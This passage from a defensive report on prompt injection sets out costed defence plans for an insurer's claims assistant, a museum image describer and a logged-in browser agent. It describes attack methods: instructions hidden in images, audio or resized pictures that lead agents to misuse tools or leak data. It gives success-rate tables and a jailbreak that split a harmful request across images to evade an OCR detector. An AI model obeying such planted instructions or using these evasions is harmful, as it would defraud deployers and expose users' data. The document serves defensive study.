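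A more capable group has also used the technique. The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026) reports that the group put a prompt injection in a malicious script to interfere with AI tools that analyse code. This is evidence of real use, whereas The Hacker News' *Amazon Kiro Prompt Injection Can Exfiltrate Sensitive Data Through Kiro Powers* (2026) reports a flaw that an attacker could use to steal data from a coding tool's users.

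### What criminals discuss and sell

Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* reports that criminals on closed forums are developing and advertising tools for indirect injection, including some that hide instructions in calendar invitations. *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) reports that prices start at about $150 a month. That is less than one false payment at the insurer's cap, so even a small fraudster could afford such a tool. The advertisements don't prove that the tools work or that anyone has bought them.

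The security firm Bitsight studied posts on 16 criminal forums from February to August 2026. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026) reports that mentions of AI agents, indirect injection and MCP, the standard for connecting models to tools, rose by 67%. The figure combines all three topics, and AI agents and MCP have many legitimate uses. It also counts posts, so it measures interest rather than attacks.

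Other reports suggest that prompt injection is still a minor part of criminal business. The security firm Trellix found that AI tools for planning attacks, avoiding detection and cheating in job interviews were on sale in the first half of 2026. *EDR回避も攻撃計画も「月額」で買える？*, @IT's Japanese account of the findings, includes no prompt injection tools among the products it describes. Sophos found criminals exploring AI for deception, but only a limited number had added generative AI to their toolkits.

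### The lack of confirmed losses

None of these reports confirms that a deployer lost money or data to an indirect injection. EchoLeak was a demonstration by researchers, so it isn't a confirmed loss either.

If skilled attackers were regularly stealing large sums this way, somebody would probably have documented a case by now, which is some reason to think such attacks are still uncommon. The lack of documented cases is weaker evidence about small frauds, because a repair estimate inflated by hidden text looks like any other inflated estimate. Many deployers also don't keep the original files and prompts they would need to recognise an attack, and those that do may prefer not to publish what they find.

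### Who can plan for mostly crude attacks

A deployer can reasonably plan for crude attacks if an attacker would gain little from success and can't see the result. One example is an internal tool that summarises public web pages for employees and has no access to private data or power to act. Most of the attacks in those pages will probably be copied templates. A robust model and an inexpensive classifier may be enough, and Nasr and colleagues agree that classifiers are useful against unsophisticated attackers.

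Planning only for crude attacks is unsafe for organisations that pay, hire or rank the people who send them files, because each of those people has a reason to keep trying. It is also unsafe for companies that sell the same assistant to many customers, since an attacker can practise on one copy and use what works on all the others. Organisations with data that a government or a criminal group would pay for should expect skilled attackers too.

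The claims assistant pays the people who send it files. A £300 cap makes months of work on one attack unattractive, but a fraudster could reuse or sell a method that worked. The insurer can compare its options even though it doesn't know how many claimants will adapt.

If 50 hostile files arrive each year and 8% of them work (the highest rate Khodayari and colleagues measured), four attacks succeed each year. Each costs £32,000, or £4,300 with least privilege. The other costs are the same illustrative ones as before.

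| Defence | Yearly cost | Expected annual loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £0 | £128,000 | £128,000 |
| Least privilege | £20,000 | £17,200 | £37,200 |
| Screening that stops 90% | £24,000 | £12,800 | £36,800 |
| Screening that stops 50% | £24,000 | £64,000 | £88,000 |
| Screening that stops 10% | £24,000 | £115,200 | £139,200 |

If every attacker is crude and screening stops 90% of attacks, least privilege costs the insurer £400 a year more than screening. If attackers adapt and screening stops only 10%, least privilege saves £102,000 compared with screening, and screening is worse than no defence. Adaptive attackers would probably also succeed more than four times a year, which would widen the gap. The insurer should therefore build least privilege first unless it has good evidence that its attackers are crude. This recommendation holds only if the insurer tests the privilege limits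 as carefully as it would test a classifier.

### The incident data that would settle it

Insurers could collect that evidence from their own files. If staff examined 12,000 randomly chosen claim files and found no planted instructions, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 50 of the 200,000 files a year contained any. Staff would have to check the converted images and transcripts as well as the originals, and could not rely on searching for known phrases. At ten minutes a file and £25 an hour, the work would cost £50,000. Ten similar insurers could split the cost at £5,000 each.

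To learn whether attackers adapt, the insurers would need to link attempts by the same person and compare the wording. One claimant who sends six versions of an instruction, each changed after a refusal, is better evidence of adaptation than a hundred copies of the same template. For each case, the insurers should record the type of file, the defences in place, the number of earlier attempts, what the assistant did and how much money or data was lost. They should also publish the number of files they checked, so that readers can calculate the rate of attacks.

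## Do images and audio need defences of their own early on?

The adaptive attacks that broke 12 published defences all used text, but most of what the insurer receives is photographs, scans and recordings. A filter that reads only text will miss an instruction in a picture, so some security specialists want organisations to pay for checks on media early. Others think those checks can wait, because a payment cap works whatever kind of file the instruction came in.

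Schneider (2026) argues for early checks in *Multimodal prompt injection*, because filters built for text may have nothing to inspect when a model takes in pictures or sound directly. His first priority is to recompress and slightly blur images, which damages instructions hidden in the pixels. His third is to separate the model that reads from the model that acts.

Some of the discoverers of image attacks prefer a different order. Trail of Bits calls secure design the strongest defence and says text in an image should never start a sensitive action without the user's confirmation. NVIDIA's *Securing Agentic AI* likewise recommends moving effort from filtering inputs to checking what the model is about to do.

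The insurer can estimate what waiting would cost. Suppose voice notes account for two of its assumed 20 successful attacks a year, and an audio detector costs £30,000 a year. Without access limits, each attack costs £32,000, so a perfect detector would save £64,000. With least privilege in place, each attack costs £4,300 and the same detector would save only £8,600. (These and the other costings in this section are illustrative.)

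Even with access limits, a photograph can mislead the assistant about a repair cost. But in the earlier costing, three kinds of limit reduced the insurer's expected loss to £22,000 a year, so a check on media could save at most that much. If an insurer relies mainly on screening, however, and its classifier can't read photographs, a fraudster can evade it just by moving the instruction from an email into a photograph.

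### Pictures that get past text filters

A picture can carry a command without containing any words. NVIDIA's red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, arranged ordinary images into picture puzzles that models interpreted as commands, including one to delete a file. OCR finds no text in such a picture. The team showed demonstrations without success rates, so they show that the attack is possible but not how often it succeeds.

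The screenshot attack on the Comet browser is also a demonstration. Chaikin and Sahib reported it to Perplexity on 1 October 2025 and published it on 21 October. They also describe Fellou, another AI browser, which somewhat resisted hidden instructions but obeyed visible ones on a web page. A better check on screenshots would not have protected Fellou's users. Chaikin and Sahib blame both flaws on browsers that mix the user's request with untrusted content while being able to act.

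In August 2025, Trail of Bits showed that its image-resizing attack worked on Google's Vertex AI Studio, Gemini's website and programming interface, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and the AI service Genspark. Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size picture, so a user checking it would not have seen the resized version that the model received. The firm advises against simply looking for a safer resizing method, because the attack isn't limited to the three common methods it studied.

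Most studies that report success rates tested older models. Schneider summarises one from July 2025 in which instructions hidden in the pixels worked about 14% of the time on commercial models and up to 37% on open ones. Yeo and Choi tested images on only two models. GPT-4o followed the injected instructions, and Claude 3 partly followed them. In *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (2025), every model could read the words added to a picture of a tiger, but only the larger models followed them. A model that is better at reading claim forms may therefore also be easier to misdirect.

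### Recordings that carry instructions

The evidence on audio is more recent and more worrying. Chen and colleagues took recordings that had already worked against openly available models and sent them to commercial voice agents. The table shows the results for all six kinds of misbehaviour, and for misuse of tools, which matters most to the insurer.

| Commercial agent | Range across six kinds of misbehaviour | Misuse of tools |
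|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-Multimodal (Microsoft Azure) | 53–98% | 58% |
| Voxtral Mini (Mistral AI) | 52–97% | 65% |
| Voxtral Small (Mistral AI) | 14–65% | 41% |

The rates for Voxtral Small are lower because the team prepared those recordings on a different model, the open version of Voxtral Mini.

Adding a warning and examples of attacks to the prompt lowered most attack success rates by less than seven percentage points. Asking the model to review its own answer caught 28% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of harmless recordings. Distorting the sound and looking for a change in the model's response did little better than guessing. A detector that monitored how much attention the model gave the recording caught 93% of attacks, but only 69% when the attacker adapted. This detector also requires access to the model's internals.

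One result supports putting limits on a model's actions. When a recording contained instructions to read a calendar and email its contents, the attack on the open Voxtral Mini succeeded only 59% of the time, largely because the model often responded with a request for the user to confirm the email. The insurer's software can require that confirmation for every email.

### The same instruction as text and as a picture

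These studies show that pictures and recordings can misdirect a model, but not whether they do so more easily than text. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues tested this directly in *Render Before Reading* (September 2026) by measuring the modality gap.

One experiment used 21 pairs of harmless instructions that no single answer could satisfy, such as replying in French and replying in German. Each query gave one instruction as text and the other as a picture of text. Six models each received 420 queries, which varied which instruction was the picture and which came first. The models followed nearly every instruction given alone, in either form. When the two conflicted, every model followed the text more often. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the text about twice as often as the picture, and Kimi-K2.6 about 300 times as often.

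Zhang and colleagues then used the gap to build a defence called Pictionary. Before untrusted text reaches the model, ordinary software converts it into a picture of black letters on a white background. The operator's instructions and the user's request stay as text. The software doesn't remove or rewrite anything. It converts every tool result because it usually can't identify which ones an attacker could have written. At the insurer, it would convert claimants' emails and typed statements.

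The team tested ten models with seven fixed attacks. Its own benchmark, DirectInject, plants an instruction in a document the user supplies, and AgentDojo plants one in the results of an agent's tools. The table shows attack success rates.

| Model | DirectInject: text | DirectInject: picture | AgentDojo: text | AgentDojo: picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9% | 0% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
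| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 14.3% | 0% | 14.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 75.0% | 0% | 29.2% | 7.7% |
| Qwen3.6-plus | 96.4% | 58.9% | 60.8% | 22.3% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 80.4% | 7.1% | 50.8% | 12.3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 64.3% | 32.3% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.2% | 55.4% | 83.1% | 41.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100% | 46.4% | 90.0% | 49.2% |

Pictures never made an attack more successful, but on four of the ten models roughly half or more of the DirectInject attacks still worked.

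### Attackers who adapt to the pictures

Zhang and colleagues also used two automated attackers and seven human experts, who spent 144 hours at a cost of about $20,000. The experts could see the model's answers and tool calls, and could try each attack as text or as a picture. The team pooled all the attacks found and replayed them on six models using AgentDojo's banking tasks. A task counted as broken if any attack in the pool worked.

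| Model | Tasks broken: text | Tasks broken: picture |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83.3% | 31.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 77.8% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3% | 11.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100% | 97.8% |

This is a much harder test than most defences face, and the results for Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini are impressive. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 each improved by about one task, which is too little to rely on. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite got almost no protection, although results from the fixed attacks had suggested that pictures would roughly halve its failures.

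Haiku 4.5 with the defence did slightly better than Opus 4.7 without it. A deployer that uses a cheaper model might therefore get a large benefit from a few days of programming, but only if its model has a wide modality gap.

### What the defence costs

On 164 customer-service tasks, converting every tool result lowered the completion rate by only 0.9 to 2.1 percentage points on three models. On 100 coding tasks, where an edit fails if the model miscopies a single character, Kimi-K2.6 did as well as before, but GPT-5.4 mini fell from 66% to 56% and Haiku 4.5 from 66% to 57%.

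The insurer has the same problem with policy numbers and bank details. A misread account number looks as convincing as a correct one, so the software should take account numbers from the policy record instead of from the model's reading of a picture.

Long documents may also need to be split into pages before they are converted to images. On a set of office tasks with long tool results, Haiku 4.5 completed 90% when the results were text but only 14% when each was converted to a single tall image, partly because the supplier rejected oversized images. Splitting the results into pages raised this to 99%. Suppliers also charge more for an image than for the text it replaces, but the total cost never more than doubled in the team's measurements.

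### Where the protection runs out

Pictionary converts untrusted text into images, and Zhang and colleagues state that it offers no protection when the content is already an image, such as a photo of a dented door or a scanned estimate. The defence is therefore useful for the insurer's emails and typed statements, but not for most of the claim file.

Even for text, the protection depends on what the attacker wants. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, made a similar comparison on six models, using planted instructions to add a line to an answer, change its format or replace it. Putting the instructions in pictures made the first two attacks less successful on every model. GPT-5-nano, for example, added the line 78% of the time when the instruction was text, but never when it was in a picture. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, still replaced its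 answer with the attacker's sentence 78% of the time with pictures, compared with 99% for text. Replacement is more dangerous for a claims summary than the other two attacks.

Extra attempts also helped the attacker. With one attempt at adding a line, attacks on Qwen succeeded 37 percentage points less often with pictures than with text. With eight attempts, the difference shrank to about three points. GPT-5-nano stayed much safer with pictures than with text, however many attempts the attacker had.

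Larger letters and sharper pictures each made Qwen more than 25 percentage points more likely to follow a replacement instruction. Blurrier pictures were safer but made its answers to ordinary questions worse. On questions that required two separate pieces of evidence, Qwen's score with pictures was only 62% of its score with text, though four of the other five models lost little or nothing. An insurer should test for this loss before adopting the defence, because checking a claim often means comparing documents.

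The most useful finding for a deployer comes from Liu and colleagues, who gave Qwen the same pages in three forms and measured how often it obeyed planted instructions to add a line or change the format. It obeyed 71% of the time with the original text, 42% with an OCR transcript and 1% with the picture of the page. An insurer that converts scans to text for its model may therefore be making the model more likely to obey planted instructions. It can still run OCR for a classifier while sending the model only the page image. This result comes from one small model, so the insurer should compare transcripts and page images on its own model.

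Audio may work in a similar way. When Zhang and colleagues converted untrusted text into speech and supplied no transcript, attacks on GPT-Audio-Mini succeeded 1.3% of the time, compared with 27.3% for text. For Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, the rates were 15.8% for speech and 50.5% for text. They call this a proof of concept, and they tested only ordinary spoken words, not the specially altered recordings that Chen and colleagues used.

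### Why pictures weaken both refusal and obedience

Other research seems to support the opposite view. A model that refuses a typed request for something harmful will sometimes answer when the same words appear in an image. Schneider describes one such attack. OpenAI responded with a detector that ran OCR on images, and the researchers then split the request across several images so that no single one looked harmful.

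The two findings are compatible because refusing harmful requests and obeying instructions are separate behaviours. Developers teach both mainly through text, so models do both less reliably when the words appear in an image. A user can therefore get forbidden material more easily, while an attacker who plants an instruction in someone else's document is less likely to have it obeyed.

The user's request can also make a model follow instructions in a picture that it would otherwise be less likely to follow. When Liu and colleagues had the user permit the instruction on a page, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite carried it out every time, even when the instruction was in a picture. An employee who tells the claims assistant to do whatever the claimant's letter asks could remove the protection in the same way.

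Zhang and colleagues found good evidence that training creates the gap between the success rates of text and picture attacks. They compared four open models before and after the models were trained to follow instructions. For Qwen3.5-9B, this training raised the success rate of text attacks from 2.4% to 69.0%, but that of picture attacks only from zero to 4.8%.

More training can also shrink the gap. The team trained three open models to follow ordinary instructions shown as pictures. Attacks through pictures then succeeded 13 to 19 percentage points more often, although the training data contained no attacks. A deployer that trains an open model to follow scanned work orders could also make it easier to attack through pictures without noticing. Training models to operate screens may narrow the gap too, so a deployer that relies on the gap should measure it again with each new version.

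### ARGUS and the need for a model's internals

A defence that acts inside the model could in principle protect every kind of file. *ARGUS* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents one for images, video and audio. Each layer of a model produces a long list of numbers called activations. Lu and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell from these numbers whether the model was following the user or a planted instruction, and in most layers the classifiers were almost always right.

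The classifier also shows which way to push the activations to favour the user:

a′ = a + αv

Here a is the original list of numbers, v is the direction associated with following the user, and α is the strength of the push. Pushing too hard makes the model worse at its task. ARGUS therefore searches for a direction that does little harm to ordinary answers and, after the first token, pushes only as hard as necessary. It acts only when a detector has found a planted instruction, and a final check replaces the answer with a refusal if the push has failed.

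| Type of file | Attack success: no defence | Attack success: ARGUS | User's task correct under attack: no defence | User's task correct under attack: ARGUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 25.1% | 0.1% | 30.9% | 46.3% |
| Video | 28.2% | 0.1% | 25.4% | 37.8% |
| Audio | 12.6% | 0% | 45.6% | 58.0% |

ARGUS took only three to six milliseconds per file. But the results come from two small open models and one form of planted instruction, so they don't show what an attacker who studied the defence could do.

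A deployer that rents a model can't use ARGUS, because the supplier's service gives customers no way to read or change the model's activations. A deployer running an open model on its own machines could install it, but would have to retrain the classifiers for each model. The insurer can ask whether its supplier uses anything similar.

Rewriting the prompt is no substitute for defences specific to images and audio. When Lu and colleagues added a warning about prompt injection, the attack success rate fell from 25.1% to 10.7% for images but rose from 12.6% to 27.9% for audio. They suspect the warning drew the model's attention to the planted instruction. Deployers should therefore test any such warning on every type of file they accept.

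### Cheap controls that deserve early money

Most insurers will get more from a few changes to how they handle files than from a specialised detector. The figures below assume that a programmer costs £500 a day.

| Control | What it does | First-year cost |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only the formats the job needs | Closes routes that bring the insurer no benefit | £1,500 |
| Resize each image once and use that version everywhere | Lets staff see what the model sees | £2,500 |
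| Remove metadata before the model reads a file | Blocks instructions in captions and other hidden fields | £1,000 |
| Keep the original and the converted version | Lets staff investigate and settle disputes | £3,000 |

The insurer might accept two image formats and PDFs, and refuse video. Schneider ranks disabling unneeded input types fifth of his six priorities, but it should come much earlier, since it costs little and works against attacks nobody has discovered yet. If a web form can replace voice notes for most claimants, the insurer can avoid paying for audio defences that barely work. It would still need another way to take statements from people who can't easily type, such as a phone call with an employee.

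Photographs sent straight from claimants' phones are often larger than a model accepts, so limiting the size of uploads, as Trail of Bits recommends, is awkward. The insurer can instead shrink each photograph to the supplier's size limit when it arrives, so that the supplier has no reason to shrink it again. The classifier, the model and the employee should all receive that smaller version.

The firm also wants users to always see a preview of what the model receives. At 550 claim files a day, nobody will study every preview, so the insurer should show it on the screen where an employee approves a payment or clears an alarm. The preview can still contain text too faint for a person to notice.

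The date and location in a photograph's metadata can be evidence of fraud, so the software can copy them into fixed fields and remove the rest of the metadata from the version that the model reads. The unaltered original belongs in storage that the assistant can't access.

The four controls cost £8,000 in total. With least privilege in place, they pay for themselves if they stop two of the assumed 20 successful attacks a year.

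Blurring and added noise are harder to justify this early, even though Schneider would start with blurring. In Lu and colleagues' tests, random noise cut attacks through images from 25.1% to 7.6% and lowered accuracy on harmless images only from 49.6% to 46.8%. But accuracy on harmless recordings fell from 65.7% to 41.0%. An insurer that needs to see a fine scratch or hear a registration number should first test any such filter on a few hundred old claims.

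## A prioritised plan for three kinds of deployment

The costings so far have compared only a few defences at a time. To draw up a budget, the insurer has to rank all the defences together, and it can't do that until it knows what the claims assistant can reach.

### The inventory

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, requires organisations that build or run AI systems to keep an inventory of their assets and the connections between them. For prompt injection, the inventory should record the answers to four questions.

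| Question | Answer for the claims assistant | Details to record |
|---|---|---|
| What untrusted media enter? | Photographs, scans, voice notes, typed statements | Who can supply each type, and every conversion before the model receives it |
| What can the system read? | Claim files and policy records | How many records it could open, and how sensitive they are |
| What can it change? | Payments, queues, its own notes | The highest value of each action, and how many it can take in a day |
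| How can data leave? | Emails to claimants, links and images on employees' screens | Every permitted address and web domain, and who owns it |

Some of these details come from *Response to Consultation*, which the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) sent to the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, in July 2026. AIUC certifies AI agents and sells insurance for them. It suggests recording the maximum value and speed of the transactions a system can make, and how long staff would need to detect and reverse a mistake.

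The insurer's £300 cap (about $375) limits the size of each payment but not the number made in a day, so 550 daily claims could produce 550 payments, worth about $206,000 in total. The insurer expects only about 110 small payments a day, so a daily limit of 150 would keep the worst day to about $56,000 and rarely delay an honest claimant.

The inventory can also show which inputs to switch off. ETSI requires developers to manage the risk from functions a system doesn't need, such as when a multimodal model is used in a system that takes only one type of input. An insurer that builds its own assistant on a rented model probably counts as a developer, because ETSI's definition covers anyone who creates or adapts an AI system.

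### The defences compared

In this table, a low cost is under $10,000 a year and a high one is over $50,000. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence in the earlier sections.

| Defence | Factor it changes | Cost | Evidence | What would move it up or down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing tasks and tools | Loss | Low, plus lost usefulness | Strong, because nobody can misuse a missing tool | Up if few claims need the task, down if staff would turn to unapproved tools |
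| Least privilege and payment caps | Loss | Medium | Strong in principle, with few adaptive tests | Up if the system can reach many records, down if its job needs them all |
| Closed outbound channels | Loss | Medium | Good, because suppliers fixed most known leaks this way | Up if it writes free-form messages, down if it sends nothing |
| Isolated reader with typed fields | Chance and loss | Medium | Good against fixed attacks, but false values get through | Up if files trigger actions, down if the job needs free text |
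| Sturdier model | Chance | Low | Good, but results vary by task and attacker | Up if access limits are hard to set, down if no test resembles the job |
| Marking untrusted text | Chance | Low | Weak against adaptive attacks | Up if most input is typed, down if most is pictures |
| Classifier | Chance | Medium | Mixed, because it catches copied tricks and misses adapted ones | Up if attackers are crude, down if they can keep trying |
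| File handling | Chance | Low | Demonstrated attacks, but no measured benefit | Up if strangers supply files, down if the system reads only text |
| Audio or image detector | Chance | Medium | Weak, with few tests | Up if many attacks use that medium, down if a web form can replace it |
| Human approval | Chance | Rises with volume | Two experiments, in which many people approved attacks | Up if actions are rare and irreversible, down if requests are constant |
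| Monitoring and recovery | Loss | Low to medium | Mostly reasoning and case studies | Up if staff can reverse the harm, down if the main harm is a leak |
| Full CaMeL-style system | Chance and loss | High | Good on benchmarks, with little commercial use | Up if attacks are frequent and costly, down if tasks are unpredictable |

### Ranking the defences for the claims assistant

The ranking starts from the first worked example, in which 50 attempts a year, a 10% chance of success and a $40,000 loss per success gave an expected annual loss of $200,000. The later costings used the same loss per attack (£32,000, at an assumed $1.25 to the pound) but assumed 20 successful attacks a year rather than five. Some defences that were worth buying in those costings are therefore not worth buying at this lower attack rate.

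Most of the costs below are the earlier ones converted to dollars. Least privilege costs less than the $60,000 access project in the first example because the assistant has only a few tools. "Basics" means file handling, marks around untrusted text, logs of tool calls, a switch that stops the assistant, and summaries shown to employees as plain text. All the figures are illustrative assumptions, and those in each row apply once the insurer has bought the defences above it.

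| Defence | Yearly cost | Assumed effect | Loss avoided | Net benefit | Loss remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Least privilege and caps | $25,000 | Loss per success falls to $5,375 | $173,125 | $148,125 | $26,875 |
| 2. Sturdier model, with yearly tests | $5,000 | Half as many attacks succeed | $13,438 | $8,438 | $13,438 |
| 3. Basics | $7,000 | Remaining loss falls by 20% | $2,688 | −$4,312 | $10,750 |

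The next table shows what each of the other defences would be worth if it were bought fourth. The last column shows how large the remaining loss would have to be for the defence to recover its cost.

| Defence | Yearly cost | Share of remaining loss removed | Net benefit | Pays for itself above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed outbound channels | $18,750 | 40% | −$14,450 | $46,900 |
| Isolated reader | $18,750 | 35% | −$14,988 | $53,600 |
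| Classifier | $30,000 | 50% | −$24,625 | $60,000 |
| Approval, monitoring and recovery package | $37,500 | 50% | −$32,125 | $75,000 |
| Audio detector | $37,500 | 10% | −$36,425 | $375,000 |
| Full CaMeL-style system | $125,000 | 100% at best | −$114,250 | $125,000 |

Least privilege and a sturdier model together avoid more than 90% of the insurer's expected loss, and no further defence would save more than it costs. Comparing whole combinations of defences also favours this pair, which has the lowest total of spending and remaining loss, at about $43,400 a year.

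The basics add about $4,300 a year and raise that total to $47,750, but the insurer should still buy them. Without logs it could never replace its guess of 50 attempts, and ETSI requires both logs and an incident plan.

An insurer with only $5,000 should buy the model first, which would save $100,000. It should still add least privilege when it can afford the $25,000 cost, because that would save another $86,600.

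Closing outbound channels comes just below the cut-off, but the insurer can get much of the benefit by not letting the assistant write free-form emails.

### How the order changes when the assumptions are wrong

The next table changes one assumption at a time by a factor of three and shows which combination then has the lowest total cost.

| Change | Best combination |
|---|---|
| None | Least privilege, sturdier model |
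| A third as many attempts, or a third of the loss from each success | Least privilege |
| Three times as many attempts, or three times the loss | Least privilege, sturdier model, basics |
| Least privilege leaves three times as much loss | Least privilege, sturdier model, basics |
| Least privilege costs three times as much | Sturdier model, basics, closed outbound channels |
| The sturdier model costs three times as much, or stops a third as many attacks | Least privilege |
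| Any one of the six other defences costs a third as much | Least privilege, sturdier model |

Least privilege stays in the best combination unless its cost triples to $75,000. Even then, the insurer might buy it, because without it a single attack could leak the whole customer database, and the insurer may have decided it can't accept that loss.

The sturdier model's second place is less certain. It drops out in two rows of the table, and it could become somewhat less useful during the year as attackers get better models. But the insurer has to choose some model anyway, so it loses little by testing a few candidates first.

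Most of the defences below the cut-off stay there, but a larger change would bring in several of them. The earlier costing, with 20 successful attacks and no change of model, left the equivalent of $107,500 after least privilege. That is more than enough for any one of closed outbound channels, an isolated reader or a classifier to pay for itself as the next purchase. The number of attacks is therefore the most useful thing for the insurer to measure after launch.

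### The first year, stage by stage

The insurer can now turn the ranking into a schedule. The numerical limits in the last column are illustrative.

| When | Step | Owner | Test | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Inventory and choice of tasks | Head of claims | A colleague follows one real claim through the system and looks for anything missing | No launch while any permission lacks a reason |
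| Before launch | Least privilege and caps | Head of IT | A tester tries forbidden lookups and payments with the assistant's own credentials | No launch if any attempt succeeds |
| Before launch | Choice of model | Head of security | Each candidate faces the same few hundred attacks and 200 harmless requests | Reject a model that obeys more than 5% of the attacks or drops more than 5% of the requests |
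| Before launch | Basics | Head of IT | Staff stop the assistant and retrieve the exact image it read | No launch if this takes over 15 minutes |
| First three months | The assistant suggests and employees decide | Claims manager | Compare its suggested payments with employees' decisions on 3,000 random claims | No automatic payments after a serious error until staff fix the cause and repeat the test |
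| First three months | Count of attacks | Head of fraud | Examine 2,750 random files and every refused tool call | Buy no further defences if this finds no attacks |
| Rest of the year | Capped payments without an employee | Head of claims | Independent testers use adaptive attacks, and staff recover a test payment | Go back to suggestions if a payment breaks a limit or false payments exceed $2,000 in a month |
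| End of the year | Review of the other defences | Finance director | Recalculate the remaining loss from the logs | Buy only defences that would now pay for themselves |

Testing least privilege takes little effort because the tester doesn't have to fool the model. David C advises assuming that an attacker has direct access to the tools, so the insurer can give a tester that access.

The three-month trial costs about $15,600 because employees still approve small payments that the assistant could have handled. Roughly 10,000 such payments arise in that time, so finding 3,000 to compare is easy.

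The file check costs about $14,300, less than any of the defences it could justify. If the other assumptions are right, closing outbound channels would pay for itself at about 218 attempts a year. If staff find no planted instructions in 2,750 random files, the insurer can be about 95% confident that the true number of attempts is below 218 a year.

An adaptive test by experts could cost more than any other step. The seven people who attacked the Pictionary defence cost about $20,000, more than half the yearly cost of the insurer's three purchases. The insurer should save such a test for the move to automatic payments. In Help Net Security's report on the AIUC-1 briefing, Sanmi Koyejo, who leads a Stanford laboratory on trustworthy AI, similarly advises organisations with few resources to automate most testing and use human attackers only for high-stakes deployments. His laboratory found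 that choosing attacks automatically cut computing costs by 42% to 58% compared with simpler methods.

Software should enforce the urgent stopping rules. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. For example, after three refused payments in an hour, the software could switch the assistant back to only making suggestions until an employee has looked at the logs.

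The insurer also has to decide what should trigger new tests. AIUC lists changes to the model, the instructions, the connected tools, permissions, approval limits and monitoring, as well as near misses and new types of customer. It generally prefers to retest only what a change affects. Under that approach, a new model version would require new attack tests but not a new test of the payment cap.

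### An assistant that only describes images

A museum's website might use an assistant with no tools, private data or memory to describe photographs that visitors upload. A planted instruction can make the assistant give a false or offensive description, but the assistant can't make a payment or read anyone else's files.

If there are 500 attempts a year, 10% succeed and each success costs $20 in complaints and staff time, the expected annual loss is $1,000. Least privilege is already in place because the assistant has no access to restrict, and a $30,000 classifier would cost 30 times the annual loss. Even the $5,000 set of model tests is too expensive, so the museum should rely on published results and a short trial with its own pictures.

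A system that describes visitors' pictures should still show the descriptions as plain text, without links or remote images, and limit how many pictures each visitor can upload. Both take a programmer a day or two.

Two changes would make this order unsafe. If another system with tools reads the descriptions, they are untrusted content for that system, because they could carry an instruction from a photograph. If blind visitors start using the assistant to read medicine labels, one false description could cause an injury, and the museum would then have to pay for better tests or block that use.

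### A browser agent that is logged in

The third deployment is a company's purchasing agent, which works from screenshots while logged in to suppliers' websites and an email account. It reads untrusted content on almost every page, and it can spend money and send messages.

The company should first ask whether a narrow tool could do the job. If most purchases are repeat orders from three suppliers, software that can only place those orders would be far easier to protect. For work that needs a browser, the ranking below uses the same $200,000 baseline, but calculates it from 20 attempts, each with a 10% chance of success, and a loss of $100,000 per success.

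| Defence | Yearly cost | Assumed effect | Net benefit | Loss remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Model and supplier's safeguards, tested on browsing | $10,000 | 75% fewer attacks succeed | $140,000 | $50,000 |
| 2. Separate accounts with low spending limits | $5,000 | Loss per success halves | $20,000 | $25,000 |
| 3. Approval of purchases and messages | $3,125 | Employees stop 45% of remaining attacks | $8,125 | $13,750 |

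The model ranks above access limits here because software can't restrict clicks on a screen as precisely as it can restrict a payment tool. The agent also has to stay logged in to some account, so the table is based on the assumption that separate accounts only halve the loss.

The company should judge models only by their test results for browsing, because Anthropic's tests showed that a model that resists attacks well in other jobs can still resist them poorly in a browser. Choosing the wrong model could let through more attacks than the other two defences stop.

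Approval takes little staff time at the 2,000 requests a year the company assumes. The 45% is the share of malicious requests that Hossain and colleagues' volunteers stopped with the least informative approval screen, so people should stop more with a more informative one. Designs that separate the planner from untrusted parts of the agent's screen can wait, because they still make agents much less useful.

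| | Claims assistant | Image describer | Logged-in browser agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide first | Which tasks to leave out | Whether anyone will rely on it for safety | Whether a narrow tool could do the job |
| First | Least privilege and caps | Plain-text answers | Model and safeguards tested on browsing |
| Second | Sturdier model | Model with good published results | Separate accounts with low limits |
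| Third | Basics | Limit on uploads | Approval of purchases and messages |
| Reconsider if | The remaining loss exceeds $46,900 | Another system starts reading its answers | It needs a new login |

### What to tell a board and an auditor

A board needs to know what the plan costs, what could still go wrong and who has accepted that risk. David C writes that risk owners must understand that no product will remove the risk, and advises buyers to beware of any supplier that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

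The insurer could tell its board that the first three purchases cost $37,000 a year and reduce the expected annual loss from $200,000 to $10,750. If the estimated number of attempts is wrong by a factor of three, the remaining loss could be anywhere from about $3,600 to $32,000. The insurer should also warn the board in advance that, with two to three successful attacks expected a year, the chance of at least one in a year is about 90%, assuming attacks are independent. Otherwise, the board may conclude after an attack that the plan has failed.

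An auditor will want to trace each risk to a control and a test result. AIUC gives the example of an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund. The record states the aim of the control, the settings that enforce it, an independent attempt to break it, what the testers found, and the conditions of approval. The same format would work for the insurer's false payments:

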